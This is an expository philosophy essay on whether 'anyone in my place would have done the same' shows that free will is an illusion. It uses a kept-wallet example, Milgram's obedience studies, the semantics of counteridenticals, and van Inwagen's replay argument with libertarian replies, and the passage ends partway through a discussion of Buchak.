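# Free will and the "could have done otherwise" test: what the thought experiment does and does not establish

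## The thought experiment and the argument built on it

Free will is a kind of control over one's own actions, and philosophers have disputed its nature and existence since antiquity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) distinguishes two things people have meant by it: the freedom to do otherwise, and self-determination, which means being the source of one's own actions. The dispute matters outside philosophy because blame and punishment seem to presuppose such control. A popular argument against free will starts from a thought experiment: if you were in a wrongdoer's place, with the wrongdoer's body, mind and history, you would have done the same thing. The argument concludes that no wrongdoer could have done better, and that free will is therefore an illusion.

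A well-known recent version comes from the American neuroscientist and author Sam Harris, in his book *Free Will* (2012). The book opens with a crime committed on 23 July 2007, when Joshua Komisarjevsky and Steven Hayes entered a family's house in Cheshire, Connecticut, beat the father with a baseball bat, and killed the mother and two daughters. Harris finds their behaviour sickening, but he reasons that if he changed places with one of these men atom for atom, he would be that man, and no extra part of him could resist the impulse. Given Komisarjevsky's genes, life experience and brain state, he writes, "I would have acted exactly as he did." He thinks a soul would make no difference, since nobody can take credit for the soul they have, and he concludes that luck appears decisive.

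Such an extreme crime makes the reasoning harder to judge. Vinding (2025), replying to Harris, calls the passage a downward comparison, meaning one with people who seem to lack certain desirable capacities. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2014), in *Reflections on "Free Will"*, objected that the two men might be cases of pathology, and that applying a conclusion about them to morally competent adults requires further argument. A more ordinary wrong avoids this difficulty. Suppose that Dana, an adult with no disorder, finds a wallet holding $1,000 and keeps it. Eli hears about it and says that he would have returned it. A friend of Dana's answers that if Eli had been in Dana's place and exactly like her in every way, he would have kept it too.

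### The full swap and the replay

Eli and the friend can both be right. Eli is talking about himself, with his own character, coming across a wallet. The friend replaces that character with Dana's. This is a full swap, in which you imagine yourself in another person's place with that person's body, mind and history as well as their situation. The question is whether you *would* have done the same.

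Harris also relies on a different exercise, the replay, in which one imagines the same person at the same moment, with exactly the same past, and asks whether that person *could* have done otherwise. In a later passage that Dennett quotes, Harris writes that to say the two men were free not to commit their crimes is to say that they could have resisted with the universe, including their brains, in precisely the same state. The neuroscientist Christof Koch states much the same condition in Scientific American's *How Physics and Neuroscience Dictate Your "Free" Will* (2012), and credits this strong idea of freedom to Descartes.

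The swap and the replay are easy to confuse because once Eli has Dana's body, mind, history and circumstances, the imagined scene contains only Dana and her wallet, as it does in a replay. But what someone would do is still different from what they could do. Eli would not insult his grandmother at dinner, however many dinners they had, but nobody concludes that he is unable to say the words.

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as Eli's "I would have returned it." A possible world is a way that everything might have been, down to the last detail. Saying that Dana could have returned the wallet then means that she returns it in some possible world, and much of the argument over free will is about which possible worlds are relevant.

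Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single possible future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) states it in terms of possible worlds: any two that have our laws and are exactly alike at one time are exactly alike at every other time. Determinism could be true even if nobody could predict anything, and physics has not settled whether it is true.

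Moral responsibility is being open to praise or blame for what one did. Basic desert is the narrower idea of deserving blame or punishment simply for having done wrong, whether or not the blame or punishment does any good. If Eli scolds Dana only so that she will behave better next time, he is not appealing to basic desert.

### The argument in four lines

With these terms in place, the popular argument looks like this:

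1. With everything about Dana, Eli would have kept the wallet too.
2. So Dana could not have done otherwise than keep it.
3. Free will and blame both require that she could have done otherwise.
4. So Dana did not act of her own free will, and she does not deserve blame.

If the argument works for Dana, it works for every act of every person, because it does not depend on who she is or what she did. That includes good acts, so Eli would earn no credit for the wallets he returns.

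These four lines are a reconstruction. In *Defining free will away*, Nahmias (2012) complained that Harris never states his argument clearly, and suspected that it depends entirely on a definition. On his reading, Harris defines free will so that it requires something impossible, then points out that nobody can have free will in that sense. If Nahmias is right, the argument depends mostly on line 3. Harris says the popular idea of free will assumes both that people could have behaved differently and that they are the conscious source of most of their thoughts and actions. The four lines concern only the first assumption, so an attack on the second could succeed even if line 3 were false.

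The step from line 1 to line 2 is weaker than it looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally agree that a truth about what someone will do does not by itself show that she is unable to do anything else. The same holds for truths about what Eli would do in Dana's place. Determinism could support the step. If Dana's condition and surroundings, together with the laws of nature, left only one possible future, that would explain why anyone in her exact condition would keep the wallet, and would also seem to rule out her returning it.

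The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) presents this more direct route as the Classical Incompatibilist Argument. Its first premise is that someone who acts of her own free will could have done otherwise. Its second is that if determinism is true, no one can do otherwise than she actually does. The conclusion is that if determinism is true, no one acts of her own free will. The full swap makes the second premise vivid, but it gives no evidence for determinism. Anyone who feels sure that Eli would do exactly as Dana did has already assumed that Dana's condition determines what she does.

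Line 1 depends on how much of Dana Eli takes on, and on whether the same moment, run again, must end the same way. Line 2 depends on which facts we hold fixed when we say someone "could" have acted differently, whether those facts must include the past and the laws of nature, and how we find out what a person is able to do. Line 3 is false if people can be responsible for acts to which they had no alternative, though a critic of free will may then argue that responsibility requires control over who one became. Surveys of ordinary opinion also bear on line 3, because Harris defends his definition as the popular one. Line 4 ties blame to free will, but some forms of blame may be justified without basic desert.

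### Compatibilists, libertarians and sceptics

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Compatibilists need not believe in determinism. Some argue that people in a deterministic world can still have the ability to do otherwise, and others that free will or responsibility never required it. Dennett argues that normal adults are fit to receive praise and blame because they understand what morality demands of them, respond to reasons and can control themselves. He thinks this competence is enough even if earlier causes produced it. *The Compatibilist Case for Free Will and Personal Responsibility* attributes much of the resistance to compatibilism to a confusion of causation with control. Compatibilism also fits distinctions that people already draw. Dana had a choice in a way that someone with a gun to her head does not, and that difference would remain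 if determinism were true. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Dennett cites, just over 59% were compatibilists, 13% libertarians and 12% hard determinists.

Libertarianism about free will, which is unrelated to the political view, holds that people have free will and that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. The second claim is called incompatibilism. Libertarians therefore hold that at least some human choices are not determined. They accept the impression people have when deliberating that several futures are open to them. Some have credited persons with a special power to start chains of causes. Others, including Robert Kane and Balaguer (2023), in *Libertarianism*, look for indeterminism among the ordinary events that lead to a decision. Lemos (2017), in *A Libertarian Response to Dennett and Harris on Free Will*, defends Kane's theory, on which most free acts flow from a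 settled character. Someone who returns a stranger's dropped purse without thinking may have been bound to do so, but the act is still free if undetermined choices earlier in life, which Kane calls self-forming actions, helped to form that character. In such a choice, a person is torn between two courses and is trying to take both, so they were trying to do whichever one they end up doing. Kane grants that only more knowledge of the brain will show whether people choose this way.

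Free-will sceptics hold that nobody has the free will needed for basic desert. Hard determinism, the traditional form of this view, reached that conclusion from the premise that determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) reports that it has few defenders today, largely because quantum mechanics has cast doubt on determinism. Most current sceptics, including Harris and the philosopher Derk Pereboom, argue that indeterminism would not help, since a person has no more control over a choice that comes down to chance than over one fixed by the distant past. In *Response to Daniel Dennett on Free Will Skepticism* (2017), Pereboom agrees with Dennett that people in a deterministic world would shape and control their actions in robust ways. He denies only that this sort of control could make anyone deserve blame in the basic sense.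 He keeps a kind of blame that amounts to moral protest and aims to protect people, repair relationships and improve the wrongdoer. A sceptic of his kind can still tell Dana that she did wrong and ask her to make it good.

### Who has to accept the first line

Harris writes that no intellectually respectable position allows anyone to deny that he would have acted as Komisarjevsky did. That is too strong, because a libertarian can deny it. Suppose that Dana was torn about the wallet and that nothing in her past or in the laws of nature settled her choice. Then two possible worlds can match exactly up to the moment she chooses, including in her brain, yet she keeps the wallet in one and returns it in the other. If Eli had been in her place, with everything about her up to that moment, it follows only that he *might* have kept it. In Harris's account of the crime, Komisarjevsky confessed that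 he stood hesitating over the sleeping father for some minutes before he struck. A libertarian who follows Kane can grant that much of what the two men did came from characters already formed, and still hold that the hesitation could have ended differently.

Harris thinks neuroscience rules this out, and cites experiments in which brain activity came before people's awareness of deciding to move. Lemos, drawing on the philosopher Alfred Mele, answers that the subjects in those experiments made trivial choices within a short time, so the results reveal little about someone who weighs a moral decision at length.

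Harris defends line 1 in another way in *The Marionette's Lament* (2014), his reply to Dennett. He stipulates that any random contributions stay the same too, along with every atom and charge. This makes the counterfactual true again. But if an undetermined event was part of Dana's choosing, a swap that copies the result of that event also copies her choice. Eli then ends up with the money, but nothing follows about what Dana could have done. Harris has a stronger argument that chance gives nobody control, but it grants the libertarian's point about line 1 and attacks free will in a different way.

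Some libertarians will not want to reject line 1. Molinists, who follow the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina, believe that there are truths about what each person would freely do in any circumstances, although nothing determines these truths. A Molinist could accept that Eli would have kept the wallet but deny that Dana had to. *Probabilism* (2023), a paper about moral obligation, instead takes the view that the future is open in a way that conflicts with such truths.

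Compatibilists can accept line 1. Dennett readily does, remarking that Harris would have been Komisarjevsky if he had had Komisarjevsky's genes and life experiences. Harris notes that he and Dennett agree that, given the past and the laws of nature, people can only do what they in fact do. They disagree about line 2. Dennett takes "could have done otherwise" to be about a person's abilities. We learn about those by seeing what the person does when circumstances vary a little, so we would learn nothing about them from an exact rerun. Other compatibilists accept line 2 but reject line 3, because they think Dana's responsibility depends on how she came to keep the wallet, regardless of whether she could have done anything else.

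Knowles (2025) also argues that "anyone exactly like me would have done the same" does not work as an excuse. The excuse makes sense only if external circumstances themselves made it impossible to do otherwise, as a serious threat might. Dana was under no threat, so Eli can admit that with her whole make-up he would have kept the money, and still blame her for keeping it.

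## Taking another person's place: how much of them you take on

When Eli says that he would have returned the wallet, he imagines himself in Dana's place, and he has to decide how much of her to take on. In a situation swap, he remains himself but finds the same wallet on the same street, with nobody watching. In a background swap, he also takes on her upbringing and temperament, but something of him remains. In a full swap, he takes on everything about her.

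In ordinary speech, people usually take on only the other person's situation. In *Counteridenticals and dream reports*, a study of sentences such as "if I were you," Kauf imagines two friends shopping for a dress. One loves the blue dress but cannot afford it. The other has the money but prefers the red. When the first says "If I were you, I'd buy the blue dress," she imagines a buyer with her own taste and her friend's money, though neither friend would actually buy the blue one. Eli's remark similarly imagines a finder with his own principles and Dana's opportunity.

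### Only the situation

If only Eli's situation changes, his claim "I would have returned it" is a prediction that could be wrong. It is harder to make than it looks because Eli has to imagine being in Dana's whole situation. If she was a month behind on her rent, he has to imagine being a month behind on his.

The best-known evidence about predictions of this kind comes from an obedience experiment at Yale University. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 for what he told them was a study of memory and learning. Each man drew a slip of paper to decide whether he would be the teacher or the learner, but both slips said "Teacher", and the learner was always an accomplice of the experimenter. The experimenter strapped the accomplice into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The volunteer then tested him on word pairs and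 was told to give him an electric shock for each wrong answer, each shock one step stronger than the last. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts and were labeled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", with the last two marked only XXX.

The learner received no shocks, but nearly all the volunteers believed that he did. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded once more at 315 volts, and after that the volunteer heard nothing. The experimenter told volunteers to count silence as a wrong answer and carry on. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used four set replies in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." He ended the session only if the volunteer still refused after the fourth.

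Twenty-six of the 40 men, or 65%, went all the way to 450 volts. The other 14 refused to continue at some point between 300 and 375 volts. Many of the men sweated, trembled, stuttered or dug their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter.

Milgram had also described the procedure in detail to 14 Yale seniors studying psychology, and asked them how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave. Their estimates of how many would go to the end ranged from none to three and averaged 1.2. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram adds that psychiatrists, graduate students, academics in the behavioural sciences and middle-class adults made much the same prediction. The seniors were predicting how strangers would behave, but someone who expects 99 people in 100 to refuse probably doesn't expect to go to the end themselves.

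In *Empathy for the devil* (2011), the philosopher Adam Morton offers an explanation of why such predictions go wrong. He argues that people who imagine an action concentrate on the thoughts and motives involved and give little attention to the general setting, so they are bad at imagining what they would do in a setting very unlike their own. Eli pictures the wallet and considers his principles, but he doesn't picture the rent.

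Milgram's procedure put volunteers under more strain than researchers would now allow, so later versions stop early. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, tested 70 adults and stopped at 150 volts, when they first heard the learner protest aloud. In Milgram's original experiment with these protests, 79% of those who went past this point continued to the end. Burger found obedience only slightly lower than Milgram had more than forty years earlier. But because Burger stopped at 150 volts, the conclusion that people today would go as far as Milgram's volunteers depends on their being as likely to keep going after that point. A Polish team, Tomasz Grzyb, Dariusz Dolinski and Katarzyna Cantarero, stopped at the tenth switch. Petrova (2026), in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*, reports that 88% of their volunteers obeyed every instruction from a female professor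 and 90% obeyed every instruction from a male one.

Critics have questioned whether the men in Milgram's laboratory believed they were hurting anyone. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) revisits an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of Milgram's 23 variations of the experiment, people who fully believed the shocks were real gave weaker ones on average than people who had doubts. If many of the men who obeyed had guessed that the learner was safe, they did not do the terrible thing that the Yale seniors thought almost nobody would do.

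Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) argue in *True believers*, however, that disbelief cannot easily explain how people behaved in these experiments and their many replications, and that it fits badly with what the participants said about their experience. In the 1963 study, the men rated the pain of the last shocks they gave at an average of 13.42 out of 14. The trembling would also be odd in men who thought the experiment was staged. Perry and colleagues found a difference between averages, so many believers may still have gone to the end. Their finding does suggest that 65% overstates how many people would knowingly do so.

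Other researchers accept that people gave the shocks but doubt that they did so out of simple obedience. Participants may have gone along because they thought they were serving a good cause, science. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*, calls this the most prominent current theory. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy listened to 136 of the original recordings, and their findings fit badly with it. According to Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, no fully obedient participant followed the whole procedure of the supposed memory test. These participants broke its rules in 48.4% of the shock sequences, often by reading out the next question while the learner was screaming, compared with 30.6% for those who eventually refused. Kaposi and Sumeghy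 suggest that the experimenter, who rarely corrected anyone, let the session turn into something closer to coercion.

These disputes are mostly about why people continued. If some participants doubted that the shocks were real, the gap between what observers expected and what participants did would shrink, but on the evidence so far it would not close. Eli should therefore be less sure of himself, but he should not conclude that he would have kept the wallet, since no experimenter was telling Dana to keep it. How he has handled other people's money is better evidence of what he would have done than the Yale experiments are.

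Milgram's experiment also doesn't support the claim that anyone in Dana's situation would have done what she did. Fourteen men refused, though they faced the same machine and the same four replies as the other 26. If Eli takes on only Dana's situation, he may be right that he would have done better.

### Upbringing and temperament as well

Dana's friend may answer that Eli had an easy start in life and would talk differently if he had grown up as Dana did. This is a fair point, but the background swap is vaguer than the situation swap. If Eli takes on Dana's childhood, it is unclear whether he keeps the convictions he reached as an adult, since a different childhood might never have led him to them. The more of these convictions he gives up, the less the answer is about him.

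Eli can still learn something from trying to put himself in Dana's place. Harris writes that the two murderers in his example cannot know why they are as they are, and that the rest of us cannot explain why we are not like them. Vinding replies that, read plainly, this is false, because people can find out a good deal about how genes, upbringing, beliefs and values lead some to violence and others away from it. If Harris means that nobody can trace the explanation back to an ultimate cause, he is right, but that is true of every explanation. So there are facts about how someone with Dana's background comes to keep a wallet, and Eli may find that his own honesty owes more to his parents than he supposed.

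People tend to do the background swap badly. Morton describes how people imagine having the desires of a man who abuses children and tell themselves they would have forced themselves to stay chaste for life. They take on his desires but keep their own restraint. Morton thinks they are distantly aware that they are deceiving themselves. Eli does something similar if he imagines having Dana's childhood but keeps his own adult conscience when he sees the money.

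Morton also separates knowing why someone did a thing from knowing how they were able to do it. A frightened woman hesitates on a high diving board, then dives. Anyone who knows what she wanted and believed knows why she dived, but imagining the fear as she felt it helps in understanding how she got past it. Eli may know that Dana wanted $1,000 and still be puzzled about how she got past the thought of the owner. Morton argues that decency makes this second kind of understanding harder, because people who have thoroughly absorbed a moral code no longer see certain acts as options and so struggle to imagine choosing them.

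Imagining yourself in another person's place can also give you a false sense of understanding. Morton invents a prison visitor who cannot understand a violent man until he remembers making a racist remark to a slow taxi driver. The visitor decides that both he and the violent man were irritated by some irrelevant detail about the other person. Morton doubts that the visitor felt anything close to the emotion behind the man's assaults. If Eli recalls the time he kept too much change from a shopkeeper, he may understand Dana better, or he may only feel that he does.

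### Everything

In the full swap, the person who picks up the wallet is Dana, so Eli has nothing left to predict. "If I had been her, I would have done what she did" may then mean only "she did what she did".

Adam Smith, the Scottish philosopher and economist, described an exercise very like this one in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). When he sympathizes with a friend who has lost an only son, he considers what he would suffer if he were really the friend, not what he would suffer if he kept his own character and profession and had a son who died. He writes: "I not only change circumstances with you, but I change persons and characters." Smith wanted to show that sympathy is not disguised self-love, and the exercise makes good sense for that purpose. He was trying to share the friend's grief and did not claim to learn from the exercise how he himself would have behaved.

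Philosophers of language have studied this difficulty in counteridenticals, which are counterfactuals that suppose one person or thing to be another. Kocurek's *Counteridenticals* explains why they cause trouble. On the standard theory, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a counterfactual is true if its second half holds in all the closest possible worlds where its first half holds. Most philosophers also follow Saul Kripke in thinking that facts about identity could not have been otherwise. Eli and Dana are two people, so there is no possible world in which they are one. Because there are no worlds to check, the standard theory counts any counterfactual that begins "If Eli were Dana" as true. "If Eli were Dana, he would have kept the wallet" comes out true, but so does "If Eli were Dana, he would have returned it." Maitzen (2012), answering a reader who wondered whether we can put ourselves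 in other people's shoes, gives this result as a reason to find the literal supposition absurd.

Yet people convey something when they say "if I were you". In Kocurek's example, Alice is running for mayor and talking to Beth. If Alice says "If I were you, I would vote for me," she is urging Beth to vote for Alice. If she says "If I were you, I would vote for myself," she seems to be urging Beth to vote for Beth. A theory that makes both sentences trivially true does not explain this difference.

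To solve this, Kocurek gives up the necessity of identity and develops an idea of Lewis's. In Lewis's view, to say that Alice could have been tall is to say that some possible world contains a tall person sufficiently like Alice, whom he calls her counterpart. "If I were you" then concerns worlds in which you and I share a counterpart, someone who resembles you in one respect and me in another. Lewis wanted this person "to be in your predicament with my ideas". That fits Eli's original remark very well, since it imagines somebody with Eli's ideas in Dana's predicament.

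The full swap removes every respect in which the imagined person resembles Eli. On Kocurek's theory, then, nothing seems to be left that would make the person in the story a counterpart of Eli as well as of Dana. Kauf, who has a rival account of the grammar, offers a test that supports the same conclusion. The shopper can say that in her friend's place she would choose the blue dress, and add that her friend is not choosing it. In the same way, Eli can say, "If I were Dana, I would have returned the wallet, which she did not." But if he says, "If I were Dana in every respect, I would have kept the wallet, which she did not," he is wrong, because Dana did keep it. In the full swap, the answer has to match whatever Dana did, so Eli learns nothing from it that he did not know when he heard about the wallet.

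Dana's friend could avoid talk of identity by saying that anyone exactly like Dana, in exactly her circumstances, would have kept the wallet. This claim is no longer trivial, because it depends on whether two exact duplicates must always act alike, which determinism implies and libertarians deny. But the claim is not about Eli in particular, and he adds nothing to it by imagining himself as one of the duplicates.

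The full swap still feels as if it reveals something about oneself, and the English philosopher Bernard Williams considers a version of this puzzle in his essay "Imagination and the Self". Someone who imagines being Napoleon may picture a battle from Napoleon's point of view and come away feeling that he himself might have been Napoleon. Williams asks what this "he" could be without his own body, past and character. All that remains is a bare centre of consciousness, with nothing to distinguish it from any other. He concludes that the fantasy involves only the real Napoleon and the person doing the imagining, who is rather like an actor playing a part. Likewise, when Eli imagines being Dana, he is playing Dana, and there is no third person who is both Eli and Dana.

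Peter Goldie, another English philosopher, objected in his essay "Anti-Empathy" (2011) to the very attempt to imagine being another person and go through their decision from the inside. He accepted imagining what you yourself would think and decide in their circumstances. When Dana looked at the wallet, she was thinking about the money and its owner, not about her own impatience or her resentment of rich people, even if both affected what she did. Eli has to keep these traits in mind as facts about her, so his thinking differs from hers. Dana also has to make her decision herself. If Eli makes it, it is his, and if he works out from her traits what she would decide, he is predicting her decision as he might predict the weather.

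Goldie allowed that the exercise can work when the two people do not differ in any way that matters and the choice involves no conflict, but the wallet is not such a case. His objection may also explain why the full swap makes an act feel inevitable. Anyone who treats Dana's character as a list of fixed facts and works out what follows has left out the point of view from which she still had something to decide, so the feeling of inevitability is poor evidence that her decision was already settled.

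### No self left over

Harris can accept that the full swap is trivial and reply that this is his point. In the passage Lemos quotes, Harris already grants that no part of him would remain after the swap, so no part of him could have chosen better.

He is arguing against an idea that many people find natural, that a person has a self separate from their character that could overrule it. Eli relies on this idea if he insists that he would have returned the wallet even if he had been exactly like Dana in every way. He then has to suppose that some part of him, unaffected by her brain, her history and her values, would have made the decent choice. Williams's question applies here too. If this part has no character, nothing makes it Eli's or explains why it would choose decently. If it has good values of its own, Eli gave those up in the swap. Harris's remark that nobody can take credit for their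 soul extends the same reasoning to a nonphysical chooser.

Harris has a good argument against an uncaused inner chooser who is separate from everything else about a person. It gives Eli a reason to be modest, because whatever would have made him return the wallet is part of his own make-up, which he did not choose from a neutral starting point. The argument does not settle whether it makes sense to call this luck.

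The argument does not count against the views of people who never believed in such a chooser. In the swap, Eli also gets the abilities on which Dennett bases free will. Kane's self-forming actions happen within a person's own conflicting motives and require no extra self. Even if Dana has the special causal power that some libertarians believe in, it is part of her, so Eli acquires it when he becomes her. Harris needs a separate argument to show that nobody could have such a power, or that it would not give anyone control.

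### Swapping places with someone better

Vinding asks what happens if Harris trades places with an extremely compassionate person instead of a murderer. This person regularly resists selfish desires and believes the effort is worthwhile. By Harris's own reasoning, he would then be that person, and there *would* be a part of him able to resist the impulse, because that person can resist impulses.

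Vinding compares this with basketball. If you traded places with a newborn baby, you could not pick up a ball and throw it. That is true, and you and the baby are both entirely physical organisms, but it would be misleading to conclude that people cannot throw balls, since most adults have developed the strength and coordination a newborn lacks. Similarly, most adults have more self-control than a man who breaks into a house and kills the family, and they can develop it further. Vinding worries that people who hear only about swaps with murderers will underrate what they are capable of.

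Harris can reply that the compassionate person did not create her self-control out of nothing, so the upward swap leaves no more room for an independent self than the downward one, and perhaps no more room for credit. Vinding would not dispute the first part. He shares Harris's view that human decisions are entirely physical, and he does not argue that free will exists.

The phrase "no extra part" is ambiguous. It can mean that no part of a person lies outside their whole make-up, which is true of everyone. It can also mean that nothing in their make-up can resist a bad impulse, which is true of some people and not others. By choosing two men who may well have lacked this ability, Harris makes it easy to pass from the first meaning to the second. Elsewhere in the same book, he accepts that people can act against their short-term desires and do what they think on reflection they should do,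 "to a greater or lesser degree". Dana is an adult with no disorder, so she has this ability to some degree. If Eli swaps places with her completely, he gets her self-control along with her decision to keep the money, but he does not find out whether she could have used that self-control at that moment.

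## Rewinding the moment and letting it run again

The replay is a more direct way to ask about Dana's self-control than the swap, because it leaves Eli out. Suppose we restore the world exactly as it was one minute before Dana decided, including the street, the $1,000, and the state of every molecule in her brain. This also resets her memories, so she doesn't know that she has been here before. We keep the laws of nature the same, let the minute run forward, record what she does, and then repeat the process.

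Nobody can run this experiment. If Dana found another wallet next week, she would remember the first one, so the circumstances would be different. Information Philosopher's *Exactly The Same Circumstances* traces the idea to the American philosopher William James. In 1884 he asked his audience to imagine that he walked home along Divinity Avenue, that the powers governing the universe then erased those ten minutes and put him back at the door of the hall, and that he took Oxford Street instead. He doubted that even a convinced determinist, looking at the two walks from outside, could tell which had been impossible.

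### A thousand replays

If determinism is true, then by definition Dana keeps the wallet in all 1,000 replays. If instead nothing settles her choice in advance and she has a 70% chance of keeping it, she keeps it in roughly 700 replays and returns it in roughly 300. The count would vary from one set of 1,000 replays to another, usually falling between about 670 and 730, and the proportion would tend to get closer to 70% as the number of replays grew.

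Both results look bad for free will. If Dana keeps the wallet every time, she seems to have had no alternative. If she keeps it 700 times and returns it 300 times, she had alternatives, but nothing about her before the choice, including her values, her overdue rent and her thoughts, differs between the two groups of replays. Chance seems to have made the difference. This dilemma is why sceptics such as Harris think indeterminism would not help.

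In *Two Intuitions about Free Will*, List and Rabinowicz (2014) trace the dilemma to two common beliefs: that a free agent could have acted otherwise, and that a free act is more than something "picked" at random from the possibilities. They think the two beliefs are consistent, because several acts can be possible for a person who endorses only one of them. This works well if Dana has no real doubt that keeping the money is the thing to do. In most replays she does what she endorses, and in the others she could do something else, but without endorsing it. It helps less if she is torn and could endorse either act, since her endorsement then doesn't select one of them. List and Rabinowicz also leave open whether the endorsement causes the act.

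### Alice and the 727th replay

The best-known version of the replay is in "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000) by the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen, a libertarian about free will. Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth in a difficult situation. She tells the truth, though nothing determined that she would. God then returns the universe a thousand times to its state one minute before she told the truth, while we watch.

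Van Inwagen expects the proportion of lies to settle, in the simplest case near a half. After 100 replays Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times, and after 1,000 she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. (The totals are 101 and 1,001, presumably because he counts the original choice.) After watching 726 replays, he thinks, we cannot escape the impression that the result of the 727th will be due simply to chance. But the 727th replay is no different from the others or from Alice's original choice, and it makes no difference whether God runs any replays. He concludes that if nothing determined Alice's choice, it was a matter of chance whether she lied.

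The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* gives a version of the worry that doesn't depend on the ratio of outcomes. Suppose someone decides to steal but, until the moment of choice, had some chance of deciding differently. Then there is a possible world that matches ours up to that moment in which the person makes the other decision. Nothing about the thief beforehand accounts for the difference, so the difference is luck, and the thief is not responsible for the decision.

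Libertarians have answered van Inwagen in several ways. Some accept that chance plays a part in free choices but deny that it makes them less free. Others accept that the outcomes of the replays would settle to a ratio but deny that this makes the choice a matter of chance. Buchak argues that we have no reason to expect a ratio.

### Kane: succeeding in spite of chance

Kane's theory is the leading attempt to show that chance can be harmless. In the version Lemos defends, Dana is trying to keep the wallet and trying to return it at the same time. Whichever she does in a given replay, she succeeds at something she was trying to do, so the outcome does not merely happen to her like the result of a coin toss.

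Many critics found the two simultaneous efforts implausible, and Kane (2021) gave them up in *Making Sense of a Free Will that is Incompatible with Determinism*. In the revised theory the efforts may come at different times. His example is John, who badly needs money and is thinking of robbing a church poor box, but knows the money goes to people in need. At some point John's reasons incline him towards stealing without settling the matter, and he makes an effort to choose it. His moral qualms work against this effort, and Kane supposes that the conflict stirs up indeterminacy in John's brain, so that the effort may succeed or fail. If it succeeds, John has overcome the obstacle of indeterminacy and chosen to steal, on purpose and for his own reasons.

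If the effort fails, John makes no choice at that moment and goes on thinking. Kane therefore rejects the usual replay's assumption that the same deliberation could end in either choice. On his account, Dana's effort to choose the money fails in the 300 other replays. She stands there a little longer and perhaps notices a photograph of the owner's children. If she then returns the wallet, she has deliberated differently, and the difference helps to explain what she did.

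This is an improvement, but a critic can ask the same question about the effort. Dana makes the same effort against the same qualms in all 1,000 replays, and it succeeds in 700 of them. Nothing about her explains why it succeeded in the actual case. Kane replies that people are responsible for what they succeed in doing even if they might have failed. That is true, since a burglar who forces a stiff lock is guilty of breaking in even though the lock might have held. But he would be just as guilty if his success had been certain, so the example shows at most that chance need not destroy responsibility, not that it helps create it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of enhanced control. Kane answers that without indeterminism something other than Dana would have determined her choice, but a compatibilist will not think this matters.

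Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, asks libertarians to explain how an undetermined act differs from an openly randomised one. Imagine a device in Dana's head that chooses "keep" 70% of the time. Its replays would look just like hers, yet nobody would call its output her free choice. Kane can at least point to a difference, since Dana's choice results from her effort to make it, while the device makes no effort. Critics doubt that this is enough. Moore, in *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*, examines three models of this general kind, in which events in the agent cause the act without determining it, and finds that none escapes the charge of luck.

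The philosopher Alfred Mele has worked out a theory in which the chance comes earlier. It may be undetermined which of Dana's beliefs come to mind while she deliberates, and her judgment about what is best may then determine what she does. On this view the replays differ because in some of them she happens to remember losing a wallet herself. Her decision always follows from her reasons. But she doesn't control which memories come to mind, and once they have, only one decision is possible. Most incompatibilists think that indeterminism of this kind doesn't provide what they wanted from it.

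### Agent causation: Dana herself settles it

On an ordinary view, events in Dana cause her to keep the wallet: she sees the money, wants it and judges that nobody will find out. According to agent-causal theories, Dana herself is a cause of her choice, and this cannot be reduced to causation by events in her. On these theories, she settles which choice occurs when several are open.

Course notes from the University of Notre Dame present van Inwagen's replays as an argument against this. One brain event would lead Alice to lie, and another would lead her to tell the truth. Everything about her beforehand is consistent with her causing either event. Over thousands of replays, each sometimes happens, and when we are about to watch replay number 5,087, it is surely random which will happen. If so, it was random the first time too.

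An agent causationist will object to the word "random". The onlookers can't predict replay 5,087, but that doesn't show that nobody controls it. Timothy O'Connor, a leading defender of the theory, says that he might have a probability of 0.8 of choosing to join his students at the pub and still be able to resist the inclination. We can use that probability to predict how often he would go if the situation were repeated many times, but on this view he himself determines what he does on any one evening.

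Bernáth and Tőzsér (2020), in *Rolling Back the Rollback Argument*, argue that O'Connor cannot have both the 70% probability and Dana's control. If Dana settles the result of each replay, she also settles how many wallets she keeps in total, so the 70% chance has nothing left to explain. They compare this with tossing a fair coin twice. One head and one tail is the most likely total because two of the four possible sequences produce it. But this is a reason to expect that total only if chance selects the sequence, and not if someone decides how each toss comes out.

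O'Connor can answer that the 70% reflects how strongly Dana's reasons attract her, and that she normally acts on her reasons to about that extent. But it is still hard to explain why she gives in to them about 700 times in 1,000 if her decision alone settles each case. Bernáth and Tőzsér conclude that libertarians who want this kind of control should say that free choices have no such chances.

### Buchak: no reason to expect a ratio

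Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, had already recommended this to libertarians who think that a free act cannot have a fixed chance. She disputes van Inwagen's first step, the claim that the proportion of lies would almost certainly settle down. He bases this claim on the law of large numbers, the theorem that in repeated independent trials the proportion of successes tends towards the probability of success. The theorem applies only if each trial has the same definite probability. We assume this about a coin, but in Alice's case it is what van Inwagen is trying to establish.

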